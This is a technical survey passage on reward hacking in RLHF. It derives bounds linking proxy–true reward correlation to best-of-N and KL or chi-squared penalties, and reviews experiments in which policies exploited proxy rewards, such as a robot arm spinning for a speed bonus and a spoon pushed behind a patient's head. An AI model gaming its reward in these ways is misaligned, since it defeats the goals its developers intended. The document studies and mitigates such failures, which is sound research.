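Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no training, and its divergence from the base policy has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the base policy's responses that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples could be the winner, so best-of-N makes the response $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. If ties are negligible, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and

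$$\chi^2=\int_0^1 N^2u^{2N-2}\,du-1=\frac{N^2}{2N-1}-1 .$$

For large $N$ this is close to $N/2$, while the proxy gain rises much more slowly. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of $N$ is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for $N=4$ and only 2.34 for $N=64$. The next table applies Theorem 5.1 with $r=0.8$ and gives all gains in standard deviations.

| $N$ | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
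|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 31.25 | 2.34 | −1.26 | 1.87 |

The guarantee is largest at $N=5$, where it is 0.45, and it is negative from $N=22$ onwards.

The last column assumes that the two rewards are jointly normal. Responses whose proxy score is $z$ standard deviations above the mean then have an average true reward $rz$ standard deviations above the mean, however large $z$ is. The true gain is therefore $r$ times the proxy gain and keeps rising with $N$. It would be 2.6 at $N=1{,}000$.

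The correlation and the proxy scores are the same in both columns. At $N=64$ the theorem can't rule out a loss of 1.26 standard deviations, while the jointly normal case gives a gain of 1.87. The difference comes from the responses with the highest proxy scores, which are too rare under the base policy to affect the correlation much but make up nearly all of what best-of-64 selects.

### The worst true reward that fits the correlation

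Theorem 5.1 is slightly too pessimistic even about the worst case, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* computes exactly. For each policy, an adversary picks the true reward that is worst for it among those that have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy. Finding the policy that does best against this adversary is called max-min optimisation.

The solution has a short derivation. Any true reward with correlation $r$ has the standardised form $Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part of $Z$ contributes $ra$ to the true gain, where $a$ is again the proxy gain, and the adversary controls only $W$. The policy's squared distance from the base policy is $\chi^2$. Of this, $a^2$ lies in the direction of the proxy, which leaves $\chi^2-a^2$ for $W$ to exploit. So

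$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ r\,a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}.$$

The adversary can attain this bound by making $W$ low where the policy has increased its probabilities. For best-of-N with $r=0.8$, the new bound raises the guarantee from 0.44 to 0.54 at $N=4$. At $N=16$ both bounds round to 0.19, and at $N=64$ the new one is −1.17.

Although the numbers differ, both bounds become positive at exactly the same point, when

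$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}>\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

If a policy fails this test, it does no better than the base policy under some true reward with the given correlation, so the test cannot be improved without further assumptions about the true reward.

The true reward that the adversary chooses for best-of-64 rises with the proxy score across the bottom 93% of responses, then falls steeply, and is below average for roughly the top 2%. Best-of-64 returns a response from that top 2% about 73% of the time. This pattern could arise if the highest proxy scores went mainly to responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

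Real reward models may not have errors of this kind, and planning for them can make a policy too cautious. One remedy in the same paper restricts the adversary to true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. The researchers didn't apply this version to RLHF, where each reward they used was a single score from a language model.

Either version needs a value for $r$. In the experiments, the researchers tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.4 for RLHF, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for a simulation of insulin dosing. These values are not estimates of the actual correlations. The assumed $r$ also determines how harsh the worst case is, so changing it changes both the policy and the measure used to judge it. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$ when it is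 unknown. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real developer can't do.

The paper suggests that developers who can obtain careful ratings of some outputs estimate $r$ from them and use the lower end of a confidence interval. Suppose 100 base-policy responses to one prompt give a correlation of 0.8. Fisher's z-transformation, the standard formula, then gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.86. With normally distributed scores, $r=0.8$ guarantees an improvement up to $N=21$, but the lower end of the interval guarantees one only up to about $N=12$.

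### Why better algorithms cannot remove the limit

Getting close to the best available policy is a more demanding goal than improving on the base policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how close an algorithm can get with a reward model of a given quality when it samples responses from a base policy and uses the reward model to choose among them.

Let $e^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses to a prompt, so that $e$ is its typical error. Regret is the average true reward of some good comparison policy $\pi^\star$, minus that of the algorithm. The coverage of $\pi^\star$ is

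$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the chi-squared divergence plus 1. Despite the name, a high value is bad, because it means that the base policy rarely writes the responses that $\pi^\star$ favours. Huang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm and every achievable $C$ of at least 16, there is a case in which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,e^2}$. With a coverage of 100, that is 2.5 times the reward model's typical error.

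A simplified example shows why. Suppose two kinds of response each make up 1% of the base policy's output, and the reward model gives both the same top score. The score is correct for one kind and too low by $10e$ for the other, so the mean squared error is $0.01\times(10e)^2=e^2$, as required. A policy that always writes the better kind has a coverage of 100. But the algorithm has no information about which kind is better, so in at least one of the two cases it picks the worse kind at least half the time, and its average true reward is at least $5e$ below that policy's.

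This limit has almost the same form as the penalty in Theorem 5.1. For a well-fitted reward model, the squared error is $(1-r^2)\sigma_R^2$, so $\sqrt{C\,e^2}$ equals $\sigma_R\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1+\chi^2)}$. The chi-squared penalty therefore reflects how little we can infer about rare responses from a small average error, and isn't just a weakness of the proof.

Best-of-N doesn't always reach even this limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, its regret is at most of the order of

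$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/e)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,e .$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of $\pi^\star$. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. The square root comes from the divergence formula for best-of-N, $1+\chi^2=N^2/(2N-1)$. This is at most $N$, so the reward model's average error on the response it selects is at most $\sqrt N\,e$.

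Huang and colleagues also construct cases where best-of-N loses about $\sqrt N\,e$, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of $N$, its worst-case regret shrinks only as $e^{2/3}$. A reward model with one eighth of the typical error would cut this regret to a quarter, whereas the general limit would allow a cut to an eighth. If $\pi^\star$ makes no response more than a moderate number of times as likely as the base policy does, a well-chosen $N$ gives a regret proportional to $e$, again up to logarithmic factors.

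### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-N

The number of samples has two jobs in best-of-N. It determines how likely the sample is to include a good response, and also how hard the method optimises against the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, controls the second with a separate parameter $\beta$. It aims to sample from

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

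where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy maximises the average score minus a chi-squared penalty. The algorithm first draws a batch of responses to estimate $\lambda$. It then considers responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until one is accepted or the samples run out.

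Suppose four equally likely responses have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With $\beta=1$, the constant $\lambda$ is 5/3, and the responses have probabilities of 0, 1/12, 4/12 and 7/12. With $\beta=3$, the probabilities are 3/24, 5/24, 7/24 and 9/24. Every weight is now positive, so the weights are a linear function of the score. As shown earlier, the true gain is then exactly $r$ times the proxy gain when both are measured in standard deviations.

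With the right $\beta$, the regret is of the order of $\sqrt{C\,e^2}$, which matches the general limit. Drawing more samples can't push performance below the guaranteed level, so a developer can draw as many as the budget allows. But the right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $e$, which are usually unknown, so this method also needs tuning. A KL penalty would make the weights exponential in the score, and sampling from that policy in the same way could take about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ attempts. For $R_{\max}/\beta=10$, that is about 22,000 attempts, whereas the chi-squared version needs on the order of 10, times a logarithmic factor.

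Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with known answers, so the true reward was whether the answer was correct. The next table gives the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, with up to 8,192 samples per question. GSM8K contains elementary school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
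|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, increasing $N$ in best-of-N first improved accuracy and then reduced it below the base policy's level. The pessimistic method avoided this. Elsewhere, the differences between the two methods were mostly small, and many were not statistically significant. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for each case but fixed $N$ at 8,192.

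They suggest that best-of-N did well because the true reward was binary. The best policy then spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, and best-of-N is close to optimal in that case. The results also show how conservative the worst-case bounds are. If scores were normally distributed, Theorem 5.1 would require a correlation above 0.998 to guarantee any improvement at $N=8{,}192$. These reward models probably didn't come close to that, yet all but the smallest improved accuracy on both sets of problems.

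### How large the correlation must be

Rearranging the test for a positive guarantee gives the smallest correlation that certifies an improvement:

$$r>\sqrt{1-\frac{a^2}{\chi^2}} .$$

For best-of-N with normally distributed scores, the requirement rises quickly at first and then approaches 1.

| $N$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.91 |
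| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg measured for GPT-5's scores would guarantee that best-of-$N$ raises the expected true reward only for $N = 2$. A correlation of 0.90 would extend the guarantee to values of $N$ up to the high fifties. A well-fitted reward model has that correlation if its squared error is 19% of the true reward's variance.

Training with a KL penalty needs a higher correlation than best-of-n for the same proxy gain. If scores are normally distributed, the optimal policy under this penalty shifts the whole score distribution up by $a$ standard deviations, and $\chi^2=e^{a^2}-1$. Guaranteeing an improvement then requires a correlation of 0.65 for a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, 0.96 for a gain of 2 and 0.9994 for a gain of 3. Best-of-27 also raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations, but requires only 0.83. The KL-penalised policy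 requires more because it gives more weight to the most extreme scores, even though it stays closer to the base policy in KL divergence.

Developers can therefore use a correlation measured on the base policy to certify light optimisation, but almost never to certify a proxy gain of 3 standard deviations. For heavier optimisation, they need ratings of the new policy's outputs. In the worst case for best-of-64, the true reward collapses in the top 2% of base-policy scores. A sample of 300 base-policy responses contains only about 6 from that range, while 300 responses selected by best-of-64 contain about 220.

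## Experiments that measure the correlation against a stand-in true reward

Researchers cannot observe the true reward, so they replace it with a stand-in they can compute, usually a larger reward model or a stronger language model. They sample responses from the base policy, score each one with both the proxy and the stand-in, and correlate the scores. They can then train a policy on the proxy and use the stand-in to check whether the policy's responses improved.

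Some researchers train the proxy on existing preference data and use an unrelated model as the stand-in. A weak correlation could then arise because the labels disagree with the stand-in or because the proxy generalises poorly. Others have the stand-in label the proxy's training data, so a weak correlation must come from the proxy's generalisation or from a change in the distribution of responses.

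### A small reward model against a large one

Laidlaw and colleagues made their proxy reward model by fine-tuning Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, on preference data from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and responses. Their stand-in for the true reward is an 8-billion-parameter Tulu reward model from the research institute AI2. The base policy is Pythia-1.4B after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm data.

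The two rewards correlate positively on the base policy's responses, so the proxy satisfies Definition 4.1. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a plot of the scores, which gives the sign of $r$ but not how much optimisation Theorem 5.1 would permit. They then trained the policy on the proxy five times for each setting.

| Training | True reward (median) | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
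| None (base policy) | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Proxy, best KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Proxy, best chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell by 7.21 points, which is reward hacking under Definition 4.2. With the best penalties, it rose by 0.44 and 0.57 points. Optimising a positively correlated proxy can therefore raise or lower the true reward, and here the loss was more than ten times the largest gain.

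Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best coefficients using the true reward, so the range of coefficients that work also matters. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty, from 0.00008 to 0.8. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy at five of them and the KL penalty at two. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.025 to 0.008 lowered the true reward by about four points. The chi-squared runs don't test the theory exactly, because they penalised the divergence and the theorem uses its square root.

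Laidlaw and colleagues name the preference dataset but not the model that wrote its responses, so it is unclear whether the experiment tests a reward model on its own training distribution. If that model wasn't their Pythia-1.4B policy, the result shows that a reward model can stay positively correlated with the stand-in true reward on a somewhat different policy, which is a harder test than their argument requires. The preference labels also came from AlpacaFarm rather than from the 8B model's scores. The experiment therefore supports the argument's conclusion in one case but doesn't test its premises separately.

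As a second check, Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained policies' responses with the base policy's. The chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%. The 8B reward model's scores seem to have largely failed to reflect this. If the win rates come from the same five runs, whose 8B scores had a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, no run can have scored below about 16.1. The failed run would have scored at most 0.3 points below the base policy, even though the base policy won about 88% of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons.

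### Hand-written proxies

Before Laidlaw and colleagues made correlation part of their definition of reward hacking, researchers had seen that optimising a proxy positively correlated with the true reward could reduce the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxies by hand for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy. For five of the nine, optimising the proxy better reduced the true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as larger policies switched to a different strategy.

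Pan and colleagues tested whether weak correlations explained the failures by comparing two versions of a policy, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. They ran 30 simulated episodes with each version and correlated the proxy reward with the true reward. The correlation was usually positive and strong in the early version, and lower but still high in the trained one. The most highly correlated pairs of proxy and true rewards showed no reward hacking, and a negatively correlated pair showed the most. The estimates are rough because each uses only 30 episodes. If the episodes are independent, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.90.

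Pan and colleagues found the negative correlation in the traffic task in which cars merge onto a motorway, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for what appears to be the same proxy. A proxy's correlation with the true reward depends on the policy used to measure it, and the two groups used different policies. Laidlaw and colleagues used a base policy that imitates human drivers, whereas Pan and colleagues used a barely trained controller and an optimised one. Human drivers rarely block a ramp, but a barely trained controller might do so by accident, which would raise average speed and lengthen commutes.

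Experiments on the insulin task differ in which reward they treat as true. Pan and colleagues train on the patient's health risk and treat the cost of treatment as the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues train on a proxy that prioritises the cost of insulin and treat the patient's health as the true reward. Both teams found that optimising their proxy lowered the true reward. Correlation is symmetric, so swapping the roles of two fixed rewards on the same base policy would leave $r$ unchanged.

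### How well the correlation predicts training

Of the four studies, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) has the most detailed measurements for language models. In one setting, Qwen3-8B writes short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiques them and scores them from 0 to 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 plans a first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores the plan. The Opus models stand in for human experts, who don't have time to grade every response.

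The simplest proxy is the policy's own underlying model, given the expert's grading instructions. Its scores correlated positively with the expert's. Training on the proxy raised the expert's scores at first, but they began to fall within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton define the possible improvement as the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. At its peak, training on the proxy achieved 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for research plans.

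#### Two ways to measure it

Ye and Benton derive their measure from a first-order estimate of what one small training step does. Like Shapira and colleagues, they find that the average expert score changes in proportion to the within-prompt covariance of the two rewards. To put this on a standard scale, they take each response's advantage, $A$, which is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. They then compute the correlation separately for each prompt and average the results:

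$$\rho=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{\mathbb E_y[A_{\text{expert}}A_{\text{proxy}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{expert}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{proxy}}\mid x]}\right].$$

They also compute the pooled correlation of the raw scores, but warn that it can mislead if a reward systematically favours certain groups of responses.

Like the within-prompt correlation, the average $\rho$ ignores differences in level between prompts, but it gives every prompt equal weight. Its sign can therefore differ from that of the predicted change in the expert's average score. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on a prompt where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.4 on another where they have a standard deviation of 10. Then $\rho$ is 0.2. If training rescales the proxy's advantages to the same spread on every prompt, as Ye and Benton's does, the predicted change in the expert's average score is proportional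 to the average of 0.8 × 1 and −0.4 × 10, which is −1.6.

#### How many samples it takes

Ye and Benton found that a precise measurement takes roughly 1,000 expert scores. They used 16 responses to each of 50 prompts for the stories, and 16 to each of 60 for the research plans. If the true correlation on a prompt is 0.5, an estimate from 16 responses has a standard error of about 0.19. Averaging over 50 similar prompts reduces this to about 0.03. That is precise enough to choose between sets of grading instructions, whose correlations differed by around 0.1.

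To reduce noise, Ye and Benton averaged three or six proxy grades for each response. The expert's scores are also noisy, since repeated scores for one story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the stories for one prompt differ in quality with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.74 with a single expert score.

#### What the measurement predicts

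The initial correlation was more reliable for comparing proxies of the same kind than proxies of different kinds. Among proxies that graded with a written rubric, those with higher correlations mostly led to higher peak scores from the expert. Ye and Benton also found sets of example gradings that gave the proxy a high correlation, but policies exploited these proxies sooner than the ones with rubrics.

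A positive correlation did not guarantee improvement, even on the current policy's own responses. In later rounds of training with rubrics, the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. The first-order estimate also nearly always predicted gains while the scores were dropping. It once predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that response quality can collapse much faster than it improves, because a policy may suddenly become incoherent, invent facts or write far too much.

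The experiment most relevant to Laidlaw and colleagues' argument compares proxies from successive rounds of feedback. Ye and Benton fine-tuned a proxy on the expert's critiques and scores of the base policy's stories. They trained the policy on this proxy for several hundred steps, had the expert grade the new stories, updated the proxy and repeated the process. They then restarted training from the base policy, using the proxy from each round in turn.

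Near the base policy, all these proxies had similar correlations with the expert. After several hundred steps, the later proxies had clearly higher correlations than the first. Training on the second- and third-round proxies achieved the full possible improvement, but training on the first proxy, which had learned only from the base policy's responses, did not. Measuring the correlation on the base policy could not have revealed this difference. The story-writing runs had no KL penalty, so they may have moved further from the base policy than typical RLHF does.

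### Scores alone or full critiques

Ye and Benton also compared two proxies trained on the same number of graded stories, 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more in each round. One learned to predict only the expert's numerical score, while the other learned to write out the expert's whole critique before giving a score.

With the score-only proxy, the expert's scores started to fall within 200 steps after every update. Each update sharply raised the correlation on the current policy's stories, but further training soon lowered it again. The proxy that wrote critiques was much more robust, and training on it achieved all of the possible improvement.

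The critique-writing proxy in this comparison both learns from richer feedback and reasons about each story before scoring it, so the comparison can't show how much each one helps. In a related test, proxies that learned from the expert's critiques alone did as well as proxies that learned from both critiques and scores, which suggests that the critiques contain most of the useful information. That test doesn't separate the two effects either, because all of its proxies reason.

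Fine-tuning on too little data led to a worse correlation than just giving the proxy the grading instructions. Ye and Benton needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 graded responses at the start to avoid this. They ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in their random seed peaked at noticeably different points.

### Reward models that lose accuracy as the policy moves

The experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* satisfy two premises of the argument by design. The training data come from the base policy, because the SFT policy generates all the responses in the roughly 278,000 pairs. The labels agree with the stand-in true reward, an 8B reward model called Skywork, because the preferred response in each pair is the one Skywork scores higher.

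The researchers explain that optimisation can still fail because a reward model usually can't represent the true reward exactly, so it has to be more accurate on some responses than on others. Training makes it most accurate on responses that the base policy often produces. As the policy changes, a different compromise becomes best, and no amount of extra data from the base policy will produce it. If the reward model could represent the true reward exactly, the same function would be best for every policy, and the problem would disappear with enough data.

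In a toy task, the policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a surface with many peaks. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, too few to fit the whole surface. It ranks pairs of points from the initial policy accurately, but as the policy moves, its accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward rises and then falls.

The remedy is to refit the reward model to the old comparisons with new weights. Each pair receives the weight

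$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_r\mid x)} .$$

If the new policy is three times as likely as the base policy to write each of the two responses, the pair counts nine times as much in the loss. The weighted loss then estimates the loss on the new policy's responses without new labels. In the toy task, the policy got close to the best possible reward after two refits.

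The method improved language models' results on two tasks. On Reddit post summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary RLHF produced summaries that the stand-in preferred to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Two refits raised this to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced Skywork as both labeller and judge, the refits raised the rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights may explain only part of this. Probabilities of long texts differ enormously between policies, so the method compresses the weights to keep them stable. With the settings used, no pair can count for more than about 1.002 times its original weight, although pairs that have become extremely unlikely can still lose much of theirs. The method also resets the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT policy. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of the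 time and the full method won 71.7%. Resetting the KL penalty alone, without refitting the reward model, won 67.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the loss of accuracy in language models. The SFT policy again wrote the training pairs, and the stand-in labelled them. During ordinary training on summaries, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards chance (50%) as the policy moved away from the SFT model. The proxy reward kept rising while the true reward collapsed.

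Some loss of accuracy is normal even when nothing has gone wrong, because optimisation leaves responses with more similar scores. Suppose the two rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of $r$, and optimisation shrinks the standard deviation of the proxy scores to a fraction $k$ of its original value without changing how the true reward depends on the proxy. The new correlation is

$$r'=\frac{r\,k}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}} .$$

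With $r=0.8$ and $k=0.5$, the correlation falls to 0.55 and the ranking accuracy drops from about 80% to 69%, even though the true reward still rises with the proxy as before. A lower correlation on the new policy therefore does not by itself establish reward hacking. In the experiment by Ono and colleagues, the evidence of hacking is the fall in the true reward.

They also found that ordinary training sometimes left the policy worse than the SFT model. On AlpacaFarm, the win rate against reference responses fell from 37.8% to 26.9% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and from 47.9% to 42.3% for one with 3 billion. This happened even though the labels came from the stand-in and the responses came from the base policy.

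Their own method gives less influence to responses whose scores are fragile. During training, a response becomes more likely if its score is above the average for its group of sampled responses, and less likely if it is below. For each response, Ono and colleagues compute how small a change to the reward model's last layer would move it to the other side of the average:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

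where $A_j$ is the response's advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of it, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. A response with a large advantage can still be fragile if its representation is far from the others'. Training with less weight on fragile responses raised the two AlpacaFarm win rates to 48.6% and 50.8%, and kept the reward model's accuracy on summaries at around 60%. As with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, the researchers chose the settings for every method by looking at the stand-in's verdict.

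### What a stand-in can show about human values

Most stand-ins give a reward model easier conditions than people would. One model scores every response, so the labels don't mix the goals of different raters. Ye and Benton's instructions for grading stories also specify a taste, telling the expert to be wary of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Skywork never mislabels a pair by its own standard. If reward models fail under these conditions, they would probably fail with human labels too. However, Skywork's error-free labels lack the information about preference strength that human mistakes provide.

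A high correlation with a stand-in is weaker evidence, because two language models may share a bias, such as a preference for confident or well-formatted answers, that raises the correlation between them. Suppose that human value has a variance of 1 across the base policy's responses. The proxy and the stand-in each equal human value plus a shared bias with a variance of 1 and an independent error with a variance of 0.5. The proxy then has a correlation of 0.80 with the stand-in but only 0.63 with human value. If fine-tuning makes the responses more alike, so that the variance of human value falls to 0.1 while the other variances stay the same, the correlation with the stand-in falls only to 0.69, while the correlation with human value falls to 0.25.

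Optimisation can exploit such a bias in both models at once. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on their 8B reward model to set an upper limit, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that model too. In a summarisation example from the off-policy correction study, about a dog that ate chocolate, the stand-in gives the human-written reference a score of −12.7, the ordinary RLHF summary −9.4 and the corrected method's summary −7.1. People may or may not agree with this order. The researchers say that when comparing methods in this setup, they care more about the stand-in's score than about actual human preferences.

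How much a stand-in reveals about human values depends on its own correlation with them. Let $r_{PS}$ be the correlation between proxy and stand-in, $r_{SH}$ the correlation between stand-in and human value, and $r_{PH}$ the correlation between proxy and human value, all on the same responses. Then

$$r_{PH}\ \ge\ r_{PS}\,r_{SH}-\sqrt{(1-r_{PS}^2)(1-r_{SH}^2)} .$$

Correlations behave like cosines of angles. The inequality holds because the angle between the proxy and human value is at most the angle between the proxy and the stand-in plus the angle between the stand-in and human value. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to angles of 37 and 53 degrees, which add up to 90 degrees, where the correlation is zero. So if the proxy's correlation with the stand-in is 0.8, the stand-in's correlation with human value, $r_{SH}$, must exceed 0.6 to guarantee that the proxy correlates positively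 with human value. If $r_{SH}$ is 0.9, the proxy's correlation with human value is at least 0.46. Estimating $r_{SH}$ requires human ratings of the base policy's responses.

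## Experiments on reward models that pass held-out tests

Developers usually test a reward model by checking that it predicts held-out labels. Several groups have examined what reward models that pass such tests learned, often because policies trained on them behaved badly. Bad behaviour alone doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues, who expect some correlated proxies to fail under heavy optimisation. Their claim would be wrong if reward models passed the test but correlated weakly with the true reward on the base policy's outputs.

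### Causal confusion in robot tasks

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that only correlates with what it should have learned. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn that the goal is to run right rather than to get the coin.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) looked for the same mistake in learned rewards. The researchers used simulated robots that had to touch a target (Reacher), feed a patient with a spoon (Feeding) or scratch a patient's arm (Itch Scratching). They trained an expert policy on each task's known true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to get runs of very different quality. Comparing every pair of 324 runs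 by true reward gave them 52,326 error-free labels. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 new runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate after training on the true reward | Success rate after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

The failed policies had higher learned rewards than the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning itself worked. In Reacher, the arm folds up and spins. Faster movement correlated with slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed, and a spinning arm collects far more of this bonus than the training runs did. In Feeding, most training runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reduce the signed distance between spoon and mouth, while the true reward depends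 on the absolute distance. These distances are equal until the spoon passes the mouth, but after that the learned reward keeps rising as the robot moves the spoon behind the patient's head.

More data did not reliably improve the policy. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reward model's test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the resulting policy's true reward fell from −13 to −43.

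Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. EPIC first removes reward shaping, meaning added terms that don't change which policy is best. It then computes the Pearson distance, which *STARC* (2023) defines as $D=\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, where $r$ is the correlation. Since $r=1-2D^2$, the published distances convert to correlations as follows.

| Reward model | Correlation on the training data | Correlation on the optimised policy's behaviour |
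|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Larger network | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Feeding, with all relevant inputs | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Feeding, without information about the food | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The first two rows fit Laidlaw and colleagues' account because the correlation is high on the data the reward model learned from and collapses only after the policy changes. In the third row, the correlation stays high, and the policy succeeded 97% of the time in that version of the task.

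The last row is an exception, because the correlation is already close to zero on the training data. The true reward depends on whether food reaches the patient's mouth, and this reward model could not observe the food. The resulting policy succeeded 4% of the time. A held-out test may miss such a failure when labels compare whole runs. Random actions make a run worse in many ways, so any sign of randomness helps to predict which run is better, even if the reward for individual steps is wrong. Single-turn RLHF doesn't have this mismatch between labels and rewards, since both apply to the whole response.

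The converted figures are approximate. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance and found that a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on it performed. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values may be inaccurate. Tien and colleagues show that how well the distance predicts policy performance can depend on where one measures it. In Feeding, a reward model trained on labels with about 3% errors had a slightly higher correlation on the training data than one trained on perfect labels (0.96 against 0.95), but led to a much worse policy.

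They tried penalising divergence from the training data, but unlike in Laidlaw and colleagues' later experiments, this made performance worse still.

### Training a fresh policy on a frozen reward

In robotics, researchers often train the reward model and the policy together. The policy acts, a labeller compares pieces of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. If the policy behaves well in the end, the learned reward looks like a success.

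In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) applied a harder test. They froze the learned reward and trained a new, randomly initialised policy on it. Their reward models had already passed a test based on the first policy's performance, rather than on accuracy on held-out labels.

The researchers' main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, with labels simulated from the true reward. The researchers varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling. Longer training improved the first policy but made the fresh policies worse, even though the number of comparisons was the same.

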